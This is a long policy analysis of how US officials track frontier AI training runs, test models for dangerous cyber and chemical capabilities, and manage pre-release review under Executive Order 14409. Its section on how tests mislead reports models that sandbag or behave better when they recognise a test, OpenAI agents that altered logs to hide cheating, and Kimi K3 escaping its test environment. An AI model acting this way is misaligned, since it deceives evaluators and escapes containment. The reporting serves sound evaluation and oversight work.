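Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, so officials who know who owns a cluster don't know who is training a model on it. The order addressed this separately, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to report such customers too.

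According to the Federal Register, resellers would also have to verify each foreign customer's identity. They would record the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, as well as the internet addresses the customer connected from and the times of those connections. The order's checks covered only foreigners, whereas Alstott wanted checks on anyone who ran a very large computation.

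Export controls now help the government find out who is training powerful AI. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient screens its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a broader rule covering data centers anywhere in the world. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know a data center will give a large amount of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Suppliers must also keep records of the data center's customer checks. If the data center later takes on such a customer, it needs permission even for chips it installed years ago.

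The rule also applies to customers that train models on behalf of restricted companies, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule took effect on November 19, and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says data centers already serving restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get licenses.

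The license threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The government now requires a license for a Chinese company to use a cluster less than one-hundredth the size of those American owners had to report under Biden. The export rule has a different purpose, to limit China's access to computing power, but officials now check some foreign customers more closely than any American developer.

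### What officials can still see in late 2026

The November rule also gives the bureau regular data on some chip exports. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses, unless the recipient is an American-based company and the parties to the sale file monthly reports. The reports list the parties and their ultimate owners, the destination, the product, the quantity and the computing power. The bureau should therefore learn each month how many advanced chips have gone to American-owned data centers in Malaysia, but it gets no such report for data centers in the United States.

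License files can be detailed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. By May 11, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. The files show what the government has permitted, but other evidence is needed to establish where the chips are.

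Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, shows how hard it can be to find out who is training powerful AI. The company was a major Nvidia customer and faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce did not restrict exports to the company until November 2026. Nvidia has since begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. House leaders of both parties support adding chip export restrictions to the annual defense bill.

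Inside the United States, officials depend on voluntary cooperation. The NIST testing center has agreements with five developers, and Executive Order 14409 invites developers to share models with strong cyber abilities for up to 30 days before release, as Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports. Because both arrangements are voluntary, a developer that doesn't disclose a training run breaks no federal reporting rule. Early access also comes after most of the training is over, when there is less time to fix a problem. State laws help somewhat. California regulates developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and Illinois has passed a law requiring annual outside audits. But state officials enforce these laws, which are a poor substitute for a federal agency that knows about a run while it is happening.

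The main federal proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to hire outside auditors. It was still in committee in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December 1, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's two main authors, was rewriting it. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte of California, had not agreed to the changes.

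### Chips, operations, capability or company size

Chips are the easiest thing to count before training begins. They are physical objects with sellers, buyers and serial numbers, and a large cluster needs a building and a lot of electricity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for a chip registry in its comment on Commerce's 2024 proposal. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) called for the registry to track large concentrations of hardware. A registry would show who is able to train a frontier model, but not whether they are training one, because a cluster of that size may be used only to run an existing model for customers.

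The number of operations used in training is a better indicator of what a developer is doing, and few companies reach the highest numbers. Lawmakers have kept using the order's thresholds since its revocation, perhaps because nobody has agreed on better ones. California's law, in the version that Counsel Stack publishes, uses 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that uses the same threshold and would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress used 10²⁰ operations a second to define a data center. The weakness of training thresholds is that only the developer, and perhaps its cloud provider, knows the true total for a run.

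Officials care most about a model's capability. Under a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous incidents, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Executive Order 14409 also uses a capability threshold, which is classified. A capability threshold avoids burdening the developers of harmless models that took a lot of computing to train. But a developer can't know before training whether its model will qualify, so the threshold can't give officials the early warning they need.

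Company size is easy to check from financial accounts, and a size threshold spares universities and small firms. Under the House bill, a "large" developer must have trained or started training a model above 10²⁶ operations. Over the previous three years, it must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with billions from investors but no product to sell would not count as large because it would fail the revenue test. Anthropic's proposal avoids this problem by covering developers of very large models if either their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Both versions would miss a small group that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

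These measures work better at different stages than as alternatives. Officials can use chips and planned computing operations to identify which developers to contact, then use capability tests to determine what safeguards a model needs. Exempting smaller models is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but officials should not ignore a small model that they already know is dangerous.

### Why a fixed number goes out of date

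A threshold based on training operations becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the operations needed for a given ability halve every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 could then be matched in 2026 with 1.25 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold.

Work done after initial training causes a similar problem. California and the House bill add later training to the total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting one large run into two smaller ones. Neither definition mentions the computing that a finished model does while answering, though that computing can make the model much better at hard tasks.

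In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't disclose how many operations they used in training, so there are no reliable public estimates. Neither outsiders nor the lawmakers who write the threshold into bills can tell whether it now covers five models or fifty.

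Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce official would review the thresholds at least every two years to account for more efficient algorithms and hardware, and could raise them but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if cheaper hardware pushes ordinary companies over the threshold, and the ban on lowering them protects small firms from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach. But more efficient algorithms often call for a lower threshold. The bill requires the official to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, which would be impossible if one of them needed only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Executive Order 14110 let Commerce move its thresholds in either direction.

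### Burden, secrecy and legal authority

The paperwork for Commerce's quarterly system looks small next to the cost of training a frontier model. The bureau estimated in the Federal Register that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, and thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that would average about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Companies might reasonably dispute the bureau's estimate, and the total would grow as more of them crossed the thresholds.

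A more serious objection is that the government might fail to keep the information secret. A file showing where the largest clusters are and how companies protect their model weights would be valuable to foreign spies. The bureau itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense, but that ban would not stop hackers. In 2023 Allen told senators that the bureau's main databases crashed routinely. Congress would need to pay for secure systems before it required companies to report this information.

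Companies might also not tell the truth. The act allows inspections, but the proposed rule relied on emailed notices and written answers. Chaudhry recommended a confidential channel for employees to report what they knew, which would give officials a second source at little cost.

The legal objection is that Biden stretched a Cold War defense law by using it to require AI developers to conduct tests and file reports. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, drew attention to this use of the law. The government's best reply is that the law allows officials to collect information for studies of industry and defines national defense to include homeland security. That argument is fairly strong for questions about reliability and theft, because the military buys these systems, but weaker for permanent quarterly reports on whether a model can copy itself, which look more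 like safety regulation than a study of industrial capacity. Congress could settle the matter with a short law requiring notice of very large training runs. That requirement would also survive a change of president.

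## Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

Once officials learn that a developer has a new frontier model, they need to find out what a criminal or a foreign spy could do with it. The NIST testing center does most of this work for the federal government. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, but only some of the results are public, and in June 2026 the White House told the center to stop publishing its assessments.

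### Getting hold of the model

The center tests unreleased American models under five voluntary agreements with developers, two from August 2024 and three from May 2026. According to NIST, the agreements allow the center to test models before and after release, do research with the developers and run tests in classified facilities. Testing after release matters because developers keep changing their models and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. If the center finds a flaw, it can tell the developer, who decides whether to fix it.

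Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department took down the web page about the May agreements that same month, without explanation. The text survives in an email bulletin from NIST. Transformer did not report that anyone had canceled the agreements.

The center needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can rent or download. In April 2026 it evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and on May 1 it published the results as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). In July it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 16 as the release date and July 27 as the latest date for publishing the weights. The testers therefore had at most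 11 days to test the model before anyone could download it and keep a copy.

### Choosing a danger and finding the specialists

Nobody can test a model for everything, so the center and its partners have to choose what to test. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government picked chemistry when the company asked which national security subject to start with. Other agencies can send their own evaluators, and the TRAINS Taskforce gives their specialists a regular way to comment on the work.

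Nuclear weapons are the hardest subject to test outside the government. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design and manufacture as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources, until the Energy Department decides otherwise. A developer can hire chemists to write difficult questions about toxic compounds and check the answers against published research, but its physicists would need a security clearance to see the correct answers to questions about bomb design. Specialists from the Energy Department and its laboratories therefore have to grade the answers, and they have to use secure computers because a correct answer could be secret.

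The choice of computer also affects who can see the testers' questions. If testers send them over the internet to the developer's machines, the developer may be able to read them. Running the model inside a classified facility keeps the questions secret, but the developer then has to trust the government with a copy of the model. Secrecy also limits what testers can tell the developer afterwards. They may be able to say only that the model knows too much about some stage of the work, without saying which answers were right, and engineers will find that hard to act on.

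### Testing with the safeguards off, then on

Developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards, because testers learn very little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous questions and answers the other five correctly, but answers 70 correctly without its safeguards. The score of 70 better indicates what a thief could do with the model's weights, or what a user could do after getting past the refusals.

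Testers then turn the safeguards back on and try to defeat them. The center has studied competitions in which participants invent new attacks on AI models, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. Many attackers working separately will try things that a small government team would not think of. This second stage matters because safeguards can fail, as they did on all four chatbots that GAO investigators covertly tested.

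The developer of a model with dangerous abilities must protect the weights and keep improving the safeguards, even if the safeguards are already good. A model with weak safeguards but no dangerous abilities may be embarrassing, but it needs much less attention. A single score combining abilities and safeguards would hide this difference.

### Question sets and human experts

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions with known answers. DualChem, which Scale released in October 2026, has 600 questions on molecular design, methods of making compounds and the handling of chemical information. Experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry tests relied on openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic questions that an honest chemist might ask, such as how to synthesize a protein, where the same process could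 make something good or bad.

The best of the roughly 30 models scored 67%, and the typical one scored about 50%. With 600 questions, the margin of error from chance is about four percentage points either way, so the gap is real. But FedScoop's account doesn't include a score for human chemists on the same questions. A model at 67% is a poor adviser if specialists with a library and an afternoon score 95%, but a very good one if they score 60%.

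Scale did compare the models' judgments of each question's danger with those of specialists, and found large differences. Most people who ask about protein synthesis have good reasons, so it would be reasonable for the models to answer most of the questions they had flagged as dual-use if they had weighed the benefits. However, Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the models were no more likely to refuse a question with high risk and low benefit than one with low risk and high benefit. This is DualChem's most worrying result, because it means the models' refusals were a poor guide to danger.

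Neither the accuracy score nor the comparison with experts measures uplift, which biologists have begun to study in laboratory trials.

Question sets also wear out. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, found that many of the tasks in biology tests no longer help to tell models apart. They used item response theory, a method that examiners developed for school tests. In its simplest form,

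chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

where ability belongs to the model and difficulty to the question. Take two models with abilities of 4 and 5. On a question with a difficulty of 0, they have a 98% and a 99% chance of being right, so testers learn almost nothing from it. On a question with a difficulty of 4.5, the chances are 38% and 62%. Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are also the ones that researchers think matter most for real-world risk. An official who looks only at the average score could therefore see a small rise and miss a large change in ability.

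In its publication AI 800-3, NIST recommends that testers choose an explicit statistical model before they interpret results. According to ExecutiveGov, testers can measure uncertainty more precisely with the models NIST favors than with the simple averages most of them use, provided they specify the models correctly. The difference can be large. If 600 questions cover only 60 chemical procedures, with ten similar questions on each, the margin of error is wider than four points because an AI model that has learned a procedure will answer most of the ten questions on it correctly.

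### Simulated attacks

Testers can check a model's hacking ability by giving it a computer and seeing what it does. AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. Narrow tasks each check one skill, at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

The Kimi K3 assessment included a cyber range called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps across four connected networks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model finished the attack in one of ten attempts, after evaluators gave it initial access to the network.

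Long attacks are hard because a model can fail at any step. If each of 32 steps worked 93% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would succeed about 10% of the time:

0.93³² ≈ 0.10

At 96% per step, the success rate for the whole attack rises to about 27%. A small gain in reliability at each step thus nearly triples the overall success rate, which helps explain why a model can seem harmless in one generation and dangerous in the next. This estimate is rough because the steps in a real attack are not independent and a model can often go back and try again.

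The testers also gave models 41 tasks in which they could try to take full control of a piece of software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, never succeeded. The leading American models took full control in 20 of the tasks. AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. That conclusion comes from a network without active defenders. In a real company, security staff might notice the attack and block it, and the Monterrey water utility's experience suggests that basic precautions such as changing default passwords already stop some attempts.

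### What ten attempts can show

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model performed significantly better than earlier models on multi-step attacks. The model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes is

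C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of ten. At a true rate of 6.7%, a model would still get three or more successes 2.5% of the time. At 65%, it would get three or fewer 2.5% of the time. Statisticians use those two values as the ends of the 95% interval, so the result is compatible with any true rate from about 7% to about 65%.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
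|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |

These intervals make small differences hard to interpret. Suppose Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 had attempted the same attack under the same conditions, and one had succeeded three times and the other once. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least that large would occur about 58% of the time. The results of 0 and 20 on the 41 software tasks are much stronger evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the American models, because chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

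A pass mark based on ten attempts would therefore give the wrong result for many models. If a model passed by completing the attack no more than once in ten attempts, one with a true success rate of 30% would pass about 15% of the time, while one with a true rate of 10% would fail about 26% of the time. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 5%, officials would need 59 attempts with no successes. The same statistical limits apply to the threshold for the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

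A more basic problem with using the success rate as a pass mark is that an attacker can often try more than once and needs to succeed only once. At a true rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. Even at the bottom of the interval, around 7%, it is about 50%. Officials should set the limit according to how many attempts a real attacker could make. For an attack that costs little and leaves few traces, a single success in testing should be enough to treat the model as capable of it. A low success rate is more reassuring if each failure alerts the victim. Zero successes in ten attempts should never count as proof that a model is safe, since its true success rate could still be nearly a third.

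### How a test can mislead

Some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or may perform below its ability on a dangerous task. Either would lead testers to underestimate the danger. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work. They can also train a copy of the model on similar problems and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it had been holding back. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, but Hobbhahn's testimony in September suggests that this may not remain reliable.

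Leaked questions cause a different kind of error. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, meaning that they learn those particular questions without gaining the skill behind them. Suppose a model can really answer half the questions in a set but has seen the answers to a fifth of them. It would score

(0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 50%) = 60%.

In a test of dangerous knowledge, a leak of the questions would make the model look more dangerous than it is. A leak is more harmful in a test of safeguards, because a developer that has the questions can train its model to refuse exactly those. The model will then look safer than it is, since it may still answer slightly different questions.

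Scale keeps the DualChem data private for this reason, and NIST has started to do something similar. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* on July 27 that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation would grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, which developers have not had the chance to train on. That should make the scores more trustworthy, though outsiders then have to trust that NIST has written good questions.

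Testers can also miss an agent's mistakes if they check only the result. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent testing, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. He explains that earlier methods would check whether the agent had booked the right flight, so a tester could miss a serious mistake along the way, such as sending the customer's passport number to the wrong website. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

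A high score can result from cheating. A model that finds the answer online has shown that it can search, which isn't what the testers were trying to measure. In December 2025, the center published an account of how models cheat on agent tests, with lessons from its own experience. During the July test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents interfered with logs to hide their cheating. Testers who want to review every step therefore need a record that the agents can't alter, and a person or another AI system has to read it, which is a large job when there are thousands of agents.

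The test environment can also fail to contain the model. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment and reached the open internet during an outside group's performance tests, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat. Testers who give a model hacking tasks and weaker safeguards have to expect it to attack the test environment as well.

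### The halt in publication

Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. The center had received the instruction by June 9, 2026, a week after the order. It continued to test models internally and work with other agencies.

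The White House has not publicly given a detailed reason for the halt. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that the whole administration was working closely together. The order gave security agencies a larger role in evaluating models, and some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over the process. Others were annoyed that the order had set up a new group to do work the center was already doing. These accounts come from people who spoke anonymously, so the motive for the halt is less certain than its timing.

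The halt was partial. In July the center published the Kimi K3 assessment with AISI. Khanna complained that the center's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, even though the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study both and publish evaluations as appropriate. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* shows that the center's September 2025 report on DeepSeek had included censorship among the risks. By November 8, AP reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Some related material still reached the public that autumn, including Scale's DualChem results and NIST's draft on measuring uplift. The most important missing material is the center's assessments of the leading American models.

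Members of both parties have objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, was the first to write, in a letter dated June 26. He agreed that the security agencies' expertise was essential but asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

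On August 3, five Senate Democrats asked six senior officials to explain how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones.

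Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13 to ask why officials had blocked the center's reports and removed the documents on its testing agreements. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and how the department planned to measure the dangers of open-weight models while the center had no permanent director. He requested answers by September 1. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center that AP sent for its November report.

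The administration has also resisted requests for documents. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the government's voluntary testing arrangements, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

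### When secrecy helps

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A list of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to repeat them, and a ranking of models by how well they assist with a nerve agent would help anyone trying to make one. Publishing the questions would make them useless for future tests. In nuclear work, even a model's score on a narrow topic could suggest which public information is accurate. A foreign government might also learn what American testers look for and train its models to hide it.

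Another reason is that developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and some might stop if the center could publish an unflattering result just before a product launch. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow releases and hold back innovation. Public reports could add to the pressure on developers, especially if journalists and investors treat a preliminary result as final.

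The center has few other ways to influence developers. No one is legally required to act on its findings, so a developer can ignore an unpublished warning without losing customers. The center appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the administration forced the company to suspend access to it, but according to Transformer the results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Other agencies can use the results when they buy AI systems, and the center has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support such checks. This helps government buyers but not others, such as a hospital choosing between two models.

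The center's silence also makes it hard to tell how good its testing is. Transformer found that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American center found. Outsiders can't tell whether the center missed those weaknesses or found others that the companies did not mention. Independent firms also test models for the leading developers, but AP notes that the developers can limit the firms' access or stop using them. A government tester is harder to dismiss, as long as people can see enough of its work to trust it.

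Officials could protect sensitive details without hiding the whole result. They could publish the kinds of tasks they used, the number of attempts, the success rate with its margin of error, and whether the developer had fixed the problems. They could withhold the questions, working exploits and the model's answers, and delay a report until the developer had time to repair a serious flaw. Nuclear results might have to stay secret except for a sentence saying the Energy Department had finished its review. The government published useful numbers on Kimi K3's hacking ability within days of the model's release. To do the same for American models, the center would need testing agreements that let it publish without the developer's approval, and a developer that disliked those terms could still decline to take part.

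## Deciding what happens before a model is released

Once testers know what a model can do, someone has to decide who gets it first and whether to release it to the public. Executive Order 14409 sets out the main federal process for these decisions. The process is voluntary, covers only hacking ability, and leaves the release date to the company. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to cut off public access to two Anthropic models. Critics now say the country has a licensing system that Congress never voted for.

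### What the order provides

The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to build a classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The three officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the director of NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult several White House officials and NIST. NIST's testing center had more experience testing frontier models than most of the government, but the order gave NIST only this consulting role.

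The three departments write the benchmark, which measures how well a model can hack. NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. The order is less clear about who declares a particular model covered. It assigns "such a determination" to NSA's director just after mentioning the determination of the threshold, so the phrase might refer only to the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving NSA both jobs, which is probably how the process works. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn where the threshold is or how close its model came.

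The order's "up to 30 days" of government access come before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", the organizations chosen for early access, though news reports often describe them as the last 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three. The order doesn't set how long the trusted partners have the model before the public does, so public release might follow a day later or months later.

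Trusted partners are supposed to use the time for defense. A bank that uses the model to check its own software can find and fix flaws before criminals get a similar tool. The developer and the government choose the partners together, but the order includes no selection criteria. The order separately directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. By September, companies were eager to join but unsure how, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

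The role of allied governments is also uncertain. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from Britain's AISI until American testing was finished. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, but AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

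The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits what officials can do under that section, but it doesn't stop them from using other laws, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thought officials had violated the clause would need to sue under some other law.

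### Mythos, and a canceled ceremony

Claude Mythos Preview was the main reason for the order, although the order does not name it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications by itself. The company had given it to 50 organizations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software, and wanted to add another 70. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the White House objected to the expansion, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. At that point, no order had set out how officials could influence who got a model.

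In late April the National Cyber Director's office held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about Mythos Preview and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. The eventual order was broader than this plan because it covered models intended for private customers, but weaker because it required nothing of developers.

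Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on the afternoon of Thursday, May 21. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had called the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly told Trump that people in the industry worried voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also lobbied against it.

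Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, according to some sources, several chief executives could not attend the signing. That may also have contributed to the postponement, but it doesn't explain why Trump criticized the order's contents.

The president's supporters were divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign the order. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the Trump-aligned right had asked for mandatory tests, which went well beyond the draft.

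Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. According to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, the main change was to cut government access from "up to 90 days" to "up to 30 days". The leaked draft already contained the clause disclaiming licensing, so that clause did not result from Sacks's call.

The shorter period also makes the testers' job more manageable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, had pointed out that developers once released six models in three months. If models keep arriving at that rate, the number under review at any time is the arrival rate multiplied by the length of each review:

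(6 models ÷ 90 days) × 90 days = 6 models

(6 models ÷ 90 days) × 30 days = 2 models

The testers get less time with each model, but they have two to deal with at once rather than six.

### A finished framework that the public cannot read

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been finished by its deadline. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, staff from a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia, reviewed the final version at the White House. Officials did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported discontent among developers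 outside that group.

The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and there has been no sign of its publication since. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose a review's results, or even that a review took place. The public learns about individual reviews mostly from the companies. Sam Altman, for example, confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, and he called the process productive.

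The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When reporters raised this, the White House official said that being unclassified did not mean officials had to "broadcast them to everyone". Secrecy is easy to defend for the benchmark questions but much harder for the rules on confidentiality, insider threats and the choice of trusted partners. Without seeing those rules, a small developer can't prepare to follow them, and a hospital can't tell whether it is eligible for early access.

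Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also argues that Congress needs to see the framework while it considers turning such rules into law. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group sued on September 1 for information about the framework, the legal authority behind it and the companies taking part.

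### One hypothetical model, from training to release

In this hypothetical example, a company finishes training a model on March 1, 2027, and follows every step the order describes.

| Date | Step | What the developer may decline to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Training ends and the company runs its own tests | Tell the government that the model exists |
| March 8 | The company asks whether the model is covered | Ask |
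| March 18 | Officials reply that the model passes the threshold | Take part any further |
| March 20 | The government gets access | Give access, or give the full 30 days |
| April 19 | Trusted partners get the model | Accept the partners that officials prefer, or have a partner stage at all |
| May 17 | General release | Wait any longer, since the order requires no approval |

The process here takes 77 days from the end of training, including 30 days of government access. The order sets no deadline for the March 18 reply, so the ten days allowed for it are a guess, as are the partners' four weeks. A company can save time by asking earlier, because the order lets officials assess models still under development.

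Suppose a rival finishes an equally capable model on the same day, skips the process and releases it on April 1. The rival's model reaches customers 46 days earlier, and it gives attackers the same abilities before the first company has shown its own model to its trusted partners. The first company has delayed its release and protected almost nobody. This is the central weakness of a voluntary system, and responsible companies can see it too.

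If government testers find something alarming on April 18, they can ask the company to wait, but the order gives them no power to extend the 30 days or stop the release.

### The licensing debate

The order permits every refusal listed in the table, but events in June 2026 made refusing look risky. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. A company with a public chatbot cannot easily check every user's nationality, which may be why the controls ended access for everybody.

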